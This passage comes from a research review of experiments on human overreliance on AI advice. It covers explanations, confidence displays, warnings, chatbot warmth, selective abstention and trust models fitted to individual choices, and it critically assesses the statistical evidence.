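In Study 1, overreliance without explanations was higher on medium mazes than on easy ones, as the researchers predicted. The highlighted route reduced overreliance on hard mazes by 1.7 on the scale of their statistical model, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 2.8. The estimated reduction on easy mazes was 0.2, but its interval ran from −1.7 to 2.2, which includes a reduction as large as the one on hard mazes. The study is therefore good evidence that the route helped on hard mazes, but weaker evidence that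 it helped more there than on easy ones, which is what the effort explanation predicts.

The comparison in Study 2 was not fully randomised, because the researchers reused the highlighted-route group from Study 1 and gave all 170 new recruits the written directions ("left, left, up, right"). An exploratory analysis found no difference between written directions and no explanation. This counts against the idea that any explanation, however hard to follow, makes people more willing to accept advice.

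Study 3 added two displays for hard mazes. One stopped drawing the AI's route where it hit a wall, and the other coloured the route blue from that point on. Nobody in the blue group followed a wrong suggestion, but the group had only 15 people, who saw about three wrong suggestions each. Such a display also needs a program that can detect the AI's errors, and in most real tasks that program could correct the answer instead.

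Study 4 varied the reward for being right. Pay had an effect, which favours the effort explanation over the trust and belief-updating explanations, since both predict none. The highlighted route also reduced overreliance, replicating the result for hard mazes in a new sample.

Study 5 measured how much pay participants would give up for an explanation. They could earn 100 credits for solving a maze with the AI's suggestion alone, or 50 for solving it with an explanation as well. If they took the explanation, the next offer for that option fell to 25 credits, and if they refused, it rose to 75. The pay they would still give up after five such choices was taken as the explanation's value to them. An explanation that highlighted the route was worth about 17 credits more on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more than written directions. People evidently valued explanations more when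 they saved more work, but this does not establish that people weigh the effort each time they decide whether to check a suggestion.

Before turning to mazes, the researchers preregistered two similar studies with questions about Wikipedia passages. They stopped both early because the effects appeared small, and they did not report the results. Many participants said they had skimmed for key words, so the researchers suspected that even the hard version, with five paragraphs instead of one, was too easy. They may be right, but they formed this view after seeing the data. A designer would need to know beforehand whether a task is hard enough for an explanation to help.

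### Could habit produce the same results?

The maze results rule out the idea that people accept advice however hard it is to check and whatever they stand to gain. They don't rule out a milder version of the quick-thinking explanation, in which people accept advice out of habit unless something makes them stop. Someone who had no intention of checking may still notice a route that crosses a wall or turns blue. People may also see the right exit of a small maze at a glance, but have no answer in mind for a large one and so accept the advice out of habit.

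The effect of pay is harder to attribute to habit. But each participant earned 1 cent per right answer in one half of the study and 50 cents in the other, and the contrast may have prompted reflection. An experiment could pay one group 50 cents for every maze they finish and a second group 50 cents for every right answer. Both groups would notice the money, but only the second would earn more by checking. If the second group followed wrong advice less often than the first, reflection prompted by the money could not easily explain the difference.

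### Matching the support to the task

If the effort of checking matters, the most useful kind of support should depend on the task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of support on visual puzzles and verbal logic questions. The participants were university science and technology students, who were paid for each right answer.

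In the first study, 27 students solved visual puzzles in three stages. They were right 37% of the time alone, 50% after seeing the AI's answer, and 49% after also seeing an explanation, though the explanation made them more confident. The sample was small, and the researchers had not calculated beforehand how many people they needed, so they may have missed a modest benefit from the explanation.

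The second study randomly assigned 100 students to work alone or with one of four kinds of AI support. The AI was right on six of the ten puzzles. Students working alone scored 25%, and the groups with AI scored between 54% and 61%, with no significant differences between the kinds of support. When the AI was wrong, students who saw an explanation written by a language model still answered correctly 16% of the time, compared with 38% for students who saw the AI's probability for each option, though this difference could be due to chance.

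The results were different in the third study, where 80 students answered questions from the US law-school admission test. The AI was again right on six questions out of ten:

| Support | Followed right advice | Corrected wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
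| With a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations produced significantly higher accuracy than any other support. It is less certain that they also helped people correct errors, because the paper reports identical test statistics for accuracy and error correction. People who received these explanations were more accurate than the AI, which was 60% accurate, but no group worked without AI advice, so the study cannot establish complementary performance.

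Cohen and colleagues suggest that people must translate a verbal explanation of a visual pattern back into shapes, but can compare a verbal explanation of an argument directly with the question. This fits the effort explanation, but the study did not measure effort, and the two tasks also used different AI models. The match in format cannot fully explain the result, since the experts' explanations were also verbal but helped much less. Completeness may also matter, as *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which partial solutions from an AI reduced reliance on wrong answers, but complete solutions worked better.

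### Putting the evidence within reach

The fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* made the AI's advice easy to check for all 208 participants, who could open the two documents behind each verdict with a click. Each participant judged eight claims with an AI that was wrong about half of them. Participants saw the AI's verdict and its certainty, and the experiment randomly assigned them to receive an explanation of the verdict, an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, or neither. For each claim, they chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

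The researchers expected explanations of uncertainty to reduce overreliance. People given these explanations followed 32% of the AI's wrong verdicts, compared with 39% for people given an explanation of the verdict and 36% for people given no explanation. These differences were not significant, but both kinds of explanation reduced how much people read. Without an explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. People seem to have used the explanations to read less, with no clear change in the quality of their decisions.

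Across all groups, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that offered links to outside sources, 10% to 28% of people clicked on them. The researchers think easier access explains part of this difference. They didn't test this explanation, because no group had to work harder to reach the documents.

Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, includes the same experiment and adds an exploratory analysis of when people used the evidence. Participants agreed with the AI on 50% of claims when they said they had used the evidence and on 64% when they said they had not. Because people chose whether to use the evidence, this difference does not show the effect of using it. Someone who already doubts a verdict is more likely both to read the documents and to reject the verdict. The figures also combine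 right and wrong verdicts, so lower agreement does not necessarily mean better judgment.

### Less overreliance, more underreliance

In the meal experiment, forcing raised people's accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong, but by only 1 point overall. Since the AI was right for three-quarters of the meals, accuracy on those meals must have fallen by about 5 points, from roughly 72% to 67%. If e is the share of cases in which the AI is wrong, forcing improves accuracy only when

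19 × e > 5 × (1 − e)

This requires e to be above about 21%. If the AI were wrong in 5% of cases, the same responses would reduce overall accuracy by nearly 4 points. The calculation is rough, because it relies on differences that may be partly due to chance, and people might respond differently to a more accurate AI.

*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports a similar trade-off in two preregistered experiments, with 428 and 516 people, who judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. When a second opinion always appeared beside the AI's answer, people followed wrong advice less often but also rejected right advice more often. In the first experiment, accuracy did not change significantly, and people took longer to decide. The pattern was much the same in the second experiment, whether the second opinion was labeled as coming from another person or from another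 AI. An exploratory analysis attributed the increased rejection of right advice to second opinions that disagreed with it.

In a third experiment with 336 people, some could ask for a second opinion whenever they wanted one. Lu and colleagues compared those who asked at least once with similar participants who never saw a second opinion. Those who asked followed wrong advice less often without rejecting right advice more often, but only in the group where second opinions usually agreed with the AI. This comparison was not randomized, because people chose whether to ask. When the researchers included everyone who had the option, the results resembled those of the first two experiments.

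Reducing overreliance does not always have this drawback. In an exploratory analysis of the hard mazes, the highlighted route also raised overall accuracy. Unlike a delay, the route looks different when the AI is wrong, so it gives people a reason to reject that suggestion.

### From paid tasks to real stakes

An online worker on a flat fee earns more per hour by finishing quickly, which makes accepting advice unusually attractive. A doctor has much more to lose from a mistake, so the effort explanation predicts more checking. But a doctor may also have less time, which makes checking harder. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians had no time to read explanations of individual predictions and asked for proof that the tool had been clinically validated. The maze experiments cannot show whether high stakes or lack of time has the stronger effect, since the largest reward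 they offered for a right answer was 50 cents.

The AI in these experiments was also wrong in 20% to 50% of cases. People have less reason to check an AI that errs less often, and none of the experiments followed people through weeks of regular use, when they might learn how rare its errors are.

*AI Watchdog* reports a test of three forcing designs in a more serious setting, where 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. The designs did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition.

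Even among online workers, the results depended on details of the interface. In pilot studies for the maze experiments, adding a progress bar or giving the AI a name changed the results. A designer can't assume that an effect will be the same size in another interface, even if its direction is the same.

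## Experiments that change what people believe about the AI

Designers can also try to change reliance by changing people's beliefs about the AI. They might display its confidence, reveal its past errors, warn users about it or give it a friendlier manner. They assume this chain:

what people see → belief about the AI → reliance

As with trust, researchers can randomly assign what people see but not what they believe, so reliance may change for reasons other than the belief the researchers meant to influence.

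### Confidence scores

In a 2020 experiment, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy showed people how confident an AI was in its answers. People's trust came to match the AI's accuracy more closely, but their decisions did not become more accurate. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) attribute the lack of improvement to people's inability to tell right answers from wrong ones when the confidence scores were similar.

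Suppose an AI is right on 90% of the cases where it is confident and 60% of the rest, and each group makes up half the cases. Someone who would get 55% right alone should follow the AI every time, whether or not they see its confidence scores. The scores should lower their trust in the less confident answers, but rejecting those answers would make them less accurate. Someone who could get 70% of the less confident cases right alone would benefit from the scores, because answering those cases themselves would raise their total accuracy from 75% to 80%.

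### Learning from an assistant's record

People in the airline-forecasting study avoided a model after seeing its errors, even though it forecast better than they did. The four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* tested whether people also learn from the record of an AI that performs badly.

Each participant answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first three experiments, the adviser was a language model that the researchers told to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, a "helpful" assistant always argued for the right answer, an "unhelpful" one always argued for the wrong answer, and a "mixed" one did each half the time. In the fifth conversation, every assistant disagreed with the participant's first answer, and the researchers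 recorded whether the participant switched.

In the first experiment, 123 students learned the right answer after each conversation. In the last conversation, the helpful assistant persuaded 95% of them, the mixed one 80% and the unhelpful one 61%. In the second experiment, 128 students were not told the right answers, and the helpful, mixed and unhelpful assistants persuaded 90%, 88% and 89%.

The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. Some had conversations, and others saw only a one-line hint stating the assistant's answer. The last question was now the one that each student had been most confidently right about, so the assistant always argued for a wrong answer. The table shows how many students gave up their right answer:

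| | Conversation, helpful record | Conversation, unhelpful record | Hint, helpful record | Hint, unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% | 25% | 6% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, students learned to rely on the assistant with the better record. This is reasonable, but it also made them more vulnerable when that assistant was wrong. Without feedback, the record made no detectable difference. A direct comparison showed that the record had a larger effect in conversations with feedback than in those without (p < 0.001).

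Students without feedback noticed some bad arguments. When the assistant disagreed with them in the first four conversations, they adopted 81% of its right answers and 48% of its wrong ones. This difference disappeared with bare hints, so the arguments themselves seem to have given students reason to doubt. But rejecting bad arguments did not make them warier of the assistant.

The fourth experiment, with 386 people, compared the language model with human advisers and gave everyone feedback. The model was more persuasive in the last conversation after a helpful record than after a mixed one (90% against 55%), but the record made little difference for human advisers (51% against 45%). Participants were not told which kind of adviser they had, although 94% of those talking to the model guessed correctly. The model's messages were about four times as long as the humans', so the experiment can't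 separate the effect of beliefs about AI from the effect of longer, more detailed arguments.

### A warning to be sceptical

A designer could warn people about an AI's errors in advance instead of letting them discover the errors themselves. *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025) reports four small experiments with 131 people in total. Participants sorted either geometric shapes or real and AI-generated images into two categories, first alone and then, in a later session, with advice they believed came from an AI. The advice's accuracy started at about 90%, fell to 75%, 60% and 45% in three successive blocks, and then returned to 90%.

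Before the second session, one group read that the AI performed well despite occasional errors and that they should use its answers. The other group also read that some errors would be obvious to humans, that intuition was a useful guide to the rest, and that they should remain cautious.

The researchers measured performance with d′, which describes how well someone can tell two categories apart. A d′ of 0 means guessing, and a d′ of 2 means about 84% correct for someone who favours neither category. In both groups, d′ fell from 2.0 to between 1.3 and 1.4 during the bad advice, then recovered to 2.0. Compared with working alone, the AI's advice raised d′ by 0.89 in the group without the warning and by 0.85 in the group with it. That difference of 0.04 corresponds to about half a percentage point of accuracy at this level of performance, and the uncertainty ranges overlap.

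People who had read the warning gained detectably less from good advice (by 0.13). They also lost slightly less from bad advice, but that difference could be due to chance. Only one of the four experiments showed an overall benefit.

Participants noticed that the advice had become worse, and they reported less trust and more distrust after the bad blocks than before. (The paper's abstract states the reverse, but its results and discussion describe a fall in trust.) Yet their performance was the same before and after the bad advice, so the change in reported trust did not lead to better use of the AI.

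The paper cites another experiment in which a disclaimer did reduce overreliance. That disclaimer stayed on the screen throughout, whereas these participants read theirs only at the start. Language-model chatbots often show similar disclaimers, and their placement may matter.

### Explanations and false trust

Explanations may also change beliefs about an AI's competence by making its answers look well reasoned. Palod and colleagues tested this on 125 high-school graduates, using problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. They chose people who knew enough science to follow an explanation but probably not enough to solve the problem. Each person saw eight AI answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each one they correctly judged as right or wrong.

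The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five displays. One showed only the answer. Another added the reasoning trace, the text a language model generates before its final answer, and a third added a summary of that trace. The other two added an explanation that a separate model had written afterwards, which argued for the answer in one display and both for and against it in the other.

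| Display | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

The paper concludes that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The figures only partly support this. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers was almost the same for traces and two-sided arguments, so people distinguished right from wrong about equally well with either, but were more willing to accept any answer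 with a trace than with a two-sided argument.

The paper uses "false trust" to mean the share of accepted answers that were wrong. This share was highest when participants saw the answer alone (47.3%) and lowest when they saw two-sided arguments (40.9%). But each acceptance rate in the table is based on about 100 judgments, so chance alone could produce differences of up to about 14 points between displays, and the main text reports no significance tests. Two-sided arguments are therefore promising but unproven, and worth testing again.

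Participants' sense of understanding did not reliably indicate where an explanation came from. In 83% of cases, they rated the one-sided arguments helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the traces, even though a different model had written the arguments afterwards.

### A warm manner and the decision to check

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, who varied a chatbot's warmth in the flood-barrier experiment, also studied its effect on fact-checking in *The Decision to Verify* (2026). They gave 199 people six difficult factual questions and a chatbot that answered half of them wrongly. Some participants had a neutral chatbot, and others had a warm one that gave the same information with friendly phrases and emojis. Everyone could also search the web or consult other AI tools, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

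Warmth roughly doubled the odds that participants agreed with a wrong answer, an increase of 0.72 in log-odds (p = 0.030). The paper emphasises this result, but the estimate for right answers was nearly as large, at 0.66 (p = 0.057). Warmth may therefore have made people more agreeable in general, not specifically worse at spotting errors. Across all answers, the effect was 0.47 and not statistically significant (p = 0.077).

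These estimates also adjust for participants' confidence, how hard they thought each question was for the chatbot, and their trust in chatbots. Participants reported all three after seeing the chatbot's answers, so warmth could have influenced the reports. Adjusting for something the treatment has changed can distort the treatment's estimated effect, even in a randomised experiment.

Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended mostly on the person. Eighty-two participants opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, and 63 never did. Neither the chatbot's warmth nor the correctness of its answer detectably changed whether people checked. People who reported more trust in chatbots were less likely to open ordinary web pages, but they rated their trust at the end, so some may have lowered their ratings after finding an error.

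Participants who checked answers with other AI tools were more accurate, but opening ordinary web pages made no detectable difference to accuracy. Yazan and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions on which sources conflict, which made errors harder to catch.

### An AI that sometimes withholds advice

An AI can also decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects the way people respond to the advice they do receive. They recruited 600 people online and analysed data from the 455 who passed checks set in advance. Each participant made eight decisions about personal finance, such as how to invest $5,000. Every decision had four or five options, two of them good. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's message and could then change their choice. They never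 learned whether they had been right.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to a system that advised on every decision or to one described as offering recommendations "only when they would be highly valuable". On two randomly chosen decisions from the third to the sixth, the second system displayed only "No advice available." In the comparison group, the system instead recommended switching to another good option on two randomly chosen decisions from the same stage.

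For the last two decisions, both systems recommended a good option that the participant had not chosen. All the advice in the experiment was sound, and the researchers chose at random which advice to withhold. Any difference in acceptance therefore can't be due to the selective system giving better advice.

| Participants | Accepted advice from the system that always advised | Accepted advice from the selective system | Difference in percentage points |
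|---|---|---|---|
| The 115 who rated their financial skill highest | 38.2% | 53.3% | +15.1 |
| The other 340 | 73.4% | 68.1% | −5.3 |

The 115 people the researchers call "experts" were confident in their financial skill but were not professionals. The researchers preregistered the prediction that withholding advice would have a more positive effect on them than on the others, and the data supported it (p = 0.016). The fall among the other 340 could be due to chance.

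Wolczynski and colleagues propose that confident people find it tiring to weigh one recommendation after another against their own opinion:

withheld advice → less mental burden → acceptance of later advice

Confident participants reported less burden with the selective system than with the other one (2.14 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), while the other participants reported 2.81 with both systems. But the path through burden accounted for only 2.3 of the 15.1 percentage points of extra acceptance.

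The researchers estimated almost no direct effect beyond burden, but they would have found little even if burden played no part, because their model assumed that the direct effect was the same for both groups. A rise of 15.1 points among 115 people and a fall of 5.3 among 340 average out to roughly zero. Participants also rated their burden after making all their decisions.

### How much the null results exclude

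The researchers tested five rival explanations:

| Rival explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real skill matters, not belief in one's skill | Whether the effect depended on people's accuracy | Not detectably (p > 0.27) |
| Repeated disagreement put confident people off | Whether those who met more disagreement later accepted less advice | Not detectably (p = 0.949) |
| Scarcer advice seemed more valuable | Whether confident people became surer of the AI's advice | Not detectably (p = 0.489) |
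| People became less sure of themselves | Whether confident people's self-confidence changed | Not detectably (p = 0.833) |
| The favourable description encouraged acceptance | Whether confident people's acceptance differed before any advice was withheld | Not detectably (p = 0.784) |

Testing rival explanations is a good way to check a causal claim, because each one predicts something the researchers could measure. But a null result rules out a rival explanation only if the test was precise enough to detect the effect that explanation would require.

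The test of the description was not. It covered confident participants whose first answer was wrong. Before any advice was withheld, 60.6% of their answers changed to match the selective system's advice, compared with 56.7% for the other system, a difference of 3.9 points. Afterwards the rates were 67.2% and 41.4%, a difference of 25.8 points. In log-odds, the early difference was 0.163 with a standard error of 0.592, which gives a 95% interval of

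0.163 ± 1.96 × 0.592 = −1.00 to 1.32

This interval runs from 24 points below 56.7% to 26 points above it, so the description alone could have had an effect as large as the later one. Narrowing the margin to about 10 points either way would take roughly eight times as much data.

Comparing how acceptance changed under each system is more informative. In log-odds, it fell by 0.617 with constant advice and rose by 0.287 with selective advice. The difference of 0.904 has a standard error of about 0.60, so it could also be due to chance (p ≈ 0.13). There is stronger evidence, from a test that includes all participants, that this difference was larger among confident participants than among the rest (p = 0.022).

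Disagreement also remains a possible cause. Participants who always received advice had about two more disagreements in the first six decisions than the others. The estimated effect of each disagreement on confident people was close to zero, but the 95% interval includes a fall as large as 0.53 in log-odds. Two falls of that size would be about as large as the whole later effect.

The test of scarcity rules out much more: by its interval, confident people's faith in the AI's advice could have risen by at most about 11 points out of 100, relative to other participants. Given how closely this faith tracked acceptance, a rise of 11 points would explain only about a fifth of the difference between the groups. A follow-up experiment could settle the two open questions by varying the description and the withheld advice separately, while keeping the number of disagreements equal.

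### Effects that reverse with expertise or task

Beliefs about an AI can also spread from one task to another. In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024) asked 611 people to play a farmer predicting how much water two fictional crops would need. Participants received a simple rule for one crop but had to work out the other crop's needs from examples. They could make each prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI, which either predicted as well as possible for both crops or made systematic errors on one.

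The tasks were unrelated, so errors on one crop gave no reason to change reliance on the other. Yet people delegated the easy crop less after the AI made errors on the hard one, and delegated the hard crop more after it made errors on the easy one. A general loss of trust could explain the first change but not the second. People may instead have judged the AI's strengths by comparing the two tasks, and so seen it as a specialist in the hard crop.

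Expertise also affected how people responded to errors on the same task. On the easy crop, the people who delegated less after errors were those who could outperform the faulty AI. People of all skill levels delegated less on the hard crop, although the AI was still more accurate than almost all of them. Erlei and colleagues conclude that people need some knowledge of a task to delegate it well.

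Whether explanations help or hurt may also depend on how familiar people are with the problem. In the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who said they knew the answer judged the AI most accurately when they saw its answer alone (80%, against 62% to 79% with the other displays). Those who said they could not solve the problem did worst with the answer alone (47%, against 51% to 59%). These subgroups were small, so the pattern needs a larger test. Warmth had inconsistent effects across tasks. It may have increased agreement with a chatbot that answered factual questions but made one that argued with experts less persuasive.

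The evidence is strongest for beliefs about the AI's accuracy. When people learned the right answers, an assistant's record changed how much they relied on it, and a second experiment that randomly assigned feedback found the same result. The evidence that general warnings or a warm manner change reliance is much weaker. Withholding advice affected confident and less confident people differently, but it is unclear which belief, if any, was responsible. A company that tested a system that selectively withholds advice on all its users at once might find no average effect and drop it, even though it made the most confident users more willing to accept good advice.

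## Models fitted to individual decisions

Most of these experiments compare group averages. To study how one person decides, researchers can model that person's choices with equations that include an unobserved quantity, such as trust, and estimate the value that best explains those choices.

Suppose that people of a certain skill, working alone, give the same answer as the AI on 50% of a set of images. One of them, who can see the AI's answer, gives it on 80%. If this person keeps an answer that matches the AI's, and otherwise switches with probability θ, then

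0.5 + (0.5 × θ) = 0.8

so θ is 0.6. Nobody saw the person switch. The estimate comes from the choices together with two assumptions: that this person would have answered like the others when alone, and that agreement never makes them change their mind.

### Fit, parameter recovery and prediction

Researchers fit a model by finding the parameter values that make the observed choices most probable. A good fit is weak evidence for the model, because adding terms nearly always improves the fit.

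Parameter recovery tests whether fitting a model to people's choices can identify the parameter values behind them. Researchers simulate choices using known values, fit the model to those choices, and check whether the fitted values match the known ones. If they don't, quite different values can produce much the same behaviour, and researchers can't tell from the fit which values a real person has.

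To test out-of-sample prediction, researchers hold out some of the decisions and fit the model to the rest. A common score is

log loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the choice the person made)

A lower log loss on held-out decisions means that the model predicts them better. A coin toss scores 0.69, and a model that gave every actual choice a probability of 65% would score 0.43. The held-out decisions may come from the same people, from new people, or from people using a new interface. A designer who wants to predict the effect of an interface change needs a test on decisions made with a new interface.

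### Inferring reliance without a first answer

*AI-Assisted Decision-making* (Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a fuller version of the calculation above to study people who see the advice together with the question. Sixty online participants sorted 256 noisy pictures into 16 categories, such as bird and truck. An AI helped them with three-quarters of the pictures, and they learned the right answer each time. A third of the participants had an AI that was less accurate than the average person, another third had one that was about as accurate, and the rest had one that was more accurate.

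The unaided trials show how skilled each person is and how hard each picture is:

log-odds of a right answer alone = s × skill − difficulty

Here s measures how much skill matters for that picture. Call the resulting probability p. The model assumes that wrong answers spread evenly over the other 15 categories. When people can see the AI's advice, their chance of giving the AI's answer is

p + (1 − p) × θ, if the AI is right

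e + (1 − e) × θ, if the AI is wrong, where e = (1 − p) ÷ 15

The switching probability θ has a separate value for each combination of the person's confidence (three levels), the AI's confidence (four levels) and the AI's overall accuracy. The table of these values is the person's reliance strategy.

Steyvers and Kumar describe how the fitted strategies varied with both kinds of confidence and with the AI's accuracy. The researchers had built in part of this pattern by constraining θ to move in only one direction as self-confidence rose, so the strategies needed checking against observed behavior. They had 75 other participants answer before seeing the advice, which made switching visible. The observed switching rates followed the same pattern but differed somewhat in size. Final accuracy was also similar in the two groups. With the three AIs, it was 57%, 62% and 68% when the advice came with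 the picture, and 56%, 61% and 65% when it came afterwards.

Tejeda and colleagues did not test any rival models. On held-out trials, their model reproduced the general pattern but underestimated how much the AI helped. The assumption about wrong answers could also distort estimates of how often people switch to the AI's answer. Suppose half of people recognise a blurred cat, 30% take it for a dog, and the AI also labels it a dog. Even if nobody switched, 30% would agree with the AI. Under the model's assumption, only 3% would answer "dog" unaided, so the estimated switching probability would be about 28%.

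### Advice that changes how people weigh the facts

Li, Lu and Yin (2024) assume in *Decoding AI's Nudge* that advice changes how people weigh the facts of a case. Their 202 online participants each used six facts about each patient, such as age and blood glucose, to judge whether 30 patients had diabetes. The AI was 87% accurate. They randomly assigned participants to work alone (53 people), see the AI's answer and confidence immediately (50), see its answer after giving their own (53), or see only which two facts had influenced the AI most (46).

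The model of an unaided person is a weighted sum:

log-odds of answering "diabetes" = (weight 1 × fact 1) + … + (weight 6 × fact 6)

Each form of help changes this sum in its own way. Immediate advice shifts every weight:

new weight = old weight ± (AI's confidence × shift)

The sign is plus when the AI says "diabetes" and minus when it doesn't. Delayed advice has one set of shifts for when the AI agrees with the person's first answer and another for when it disagrees. Highlighting makes the person's judgement a mixture:

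judgement = k × judgement from the highlighted facts + (1 − k) × judgement from the others

The researchers fitted the model to half of each person's decisions and predicted the other half. They tested it against four general-purpose prediction methods and, for immediate advice, a model in which people compare expected gains.

| Form of help | Log loss, this model | Log loss, best rival | Choices predicted, this model | Choices predicted, best rival |
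|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate advice | 0.435 | 0.522 | 80.0% | 76.8% |
| Delayed advice | 0.413 | 0.446 | 82.5% | 81.2% |
| Highlighted facts only | 0.563 | 0.549 | 71.5% | 72.8% |

Part of the model's advantage comes from extra data. It started from weights estimated on the 53 people who worked alone, while the general-purpose methods had to learn each participant's habits from about 15 decisions. Li and colleagues count this as a strength, and it would help a company that knows little about each user. But it makes the comparison a poor test of whether advice changes the weights.

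A simpler mechanism, in which a person keeps the weights unchanged and adds a bonus for whatever the AI recommends, would also predict much the same choices. The researchers scaled every fact to lie between 0 and 1 and required all of a person's shifts in weight to have the same sign, so for someone inclined to trust the AI, advice always pushes the sum towards the AI's answer.

Participants also took a three-question test of whether they override a tempting wrong answer. Those who got all three right responded more to immediate advice than those who got none right. This is the opposite of what one might expect from the quick-thinking explanation, though the AI was accurate enough that following it was usually wise.

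### Types of decision-maker

A single formula may suit some people better than others. *Mix and Match* (Lu, Amin Mahmoo and colleagues, 2024) therefore models a population as a mixture of types. Under every type, a person forms their own judgement, averages their confidence in the AI's answer with the AI's stated confidence, and compares the expected values of accepting and rejecting the advice. The types differ in the person's unaided judgement, in how heavily they count a wrong answer (the perceived penalty), and in how consistently they choose the higher-value option (sensitivity). One person can act as different types on different cases.

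The researchers fitted the model to data from three earlier experiments:

| Task | Share of each type | Perceived penalty | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 26%, 74% | 0.81, 0.92 | 2.41, 4.72 |
| Loan default | 29%, 38%, 33% | 0.44, 0.52, 0.66 | 3.24, 4.73, 7.25 |
| Income | 13%, 87% | 0.61, 0.93 | 1.83, 4.40 |

In every task, the types that counted errors more heavily also chose more consistently. Lu and colleagues take this to mean that people who dislike errors think more analytically.

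The evidence that distinct types exist is weak. The researchers tried models with two to six types but never with one, so the analysis was bound to find more than one. All the types follow the same steps and differ mainly in degree. A model that divided a smoothly varying population into two or three groups could produce the same result.

The model predicted decisions only sometimes better than the alternatives, which were four general-purpose methods, a model of expected gains, and a rule that people accept advice when their self-confidence falls below a threshold. On a held-out fifth of the data, its log loss was lower than that of the best alternative for loans (0.491 against 0.515) and incomes (0.656 against 0.704), but it predicted slightly fewer choices correctly (63.2% against 64.6% for loans and 80.5% against 82.6% for incomes). The diabetes results are harder to use because five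 of the log losses are identical to those that *Decoding AI's Nudge* gives for delayed advice, although two of the five models are different. This looks like a copying error in one of the papers.

The most practical result is that Lu and colleagues could estimate people's unaided judgement from aided decisions alone. Their estimates predicted real unaided decisions about as well as a model trained on such decisions, and better when that model had few to train on. The method of Tejeda and colleagues needs unaided decisions, so an organisation whose staff always see the AI's advice couldn't use it.

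### Trust as a hidden state

The models so far hold a person's strategy fixed. In the 2023 study that compared trust with costs and benefits, Li and colleagues let it change. They used a hidden Markov model, in which a person is always in one of several unobserved states and may move to another between decisions. The model has three parts:

Pr(first state, given the person's background and the first case)

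Pr(new state, given the previous state, the current case and the last result)

Pr(accepting the advice, given the state, the current case and the last result)

Suppose people accept 90% of advice in a high-trust state and 40% in a low-trust one, and a new user is equally likely to be in either. The user rejects the first piece of advice. High-trust people do this 10% of the time and low-trust people 60%, so the chance that the user is in the high-trust state falls from 50% to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.6), or 14%. If people change state between decisions 20% of the time, the chance that the user is in the high-trust state at the next decision is 29%, and the model predicts a 54% chance that the user will accept the advice.

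Each participant judged 20 incomes with an AI that was right on 15 of them. Participants gained 10 points for a right answer and lost 5 or 20 for a wrong one, depending on their randomly assigned group. A version of the model with three states best balanced fit and simplicity. The researchers compared it with the cost-benefit model, a model that updated trust by a fixed formula, and three general-purpose methods. They fitted each model to data from four-fifths of the participants and used it to predict the decisions of the rest.

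The hidden Markov model predicted individual decisions best. The fixed trust formula sometimes predicted the group's average behaviour equally well, but was significantly worse for individuals. The paper plots these scores but does not give the numbers, so the exact margin is unclear.

It is also unclear whether the hidden state is trust. The researchers labelled the states low, medium and high according to how often people in each one accepted advice. Some of the fitted changes between states are consistent with trust. After accepting advice, people in the high state were 15 percentage points more likely to stay there if the advice had been right than if it had been wrong. But people in the low state were 19 points less likely to move up after accepting right advice than after accepting wrong advice, whereas trust should rise more after right advice. The paper gives no margins of error for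 these figures.

The researchers also removed arrows from the model one at a time. Predictions became significantly worse when the last result could no longer affect the state, or could no longer directly affect the choice. They hardly changed when the case and the size of the penalty could affect the choice only through the state. Li and colleagues conclude that the case and the penalty influence reliance mainly through trust. But a hidden state can capture anything that lasts from one decision to the next, including tiredness or self-confidence, so the result may reflect one of these rather than trust.

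A study of deepfakes, *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* (2025), also inferred changing trust from people's choices. AI advice helped participants detect the fakes equally well whether it came with the decision or after a first evaluation. In the fitted model, people's willingness to agree with the AI depended on their trust in it, which they updated according to how capable they expected it to be.

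### Learning to read an AI's confidence

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, describe trust with two numbers that can change after every result. Baseline trust, b, is the tendency to think the AI is right whatever confidence it states. Sensitivity, w, is how much the stated confidence matters:

log-odds that the AI is right, as the person sees it = b + (w × log-odds of the AI's stated confidence)

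When the person learns the result, which counts as 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, both numbers change in proportion to the surprise:
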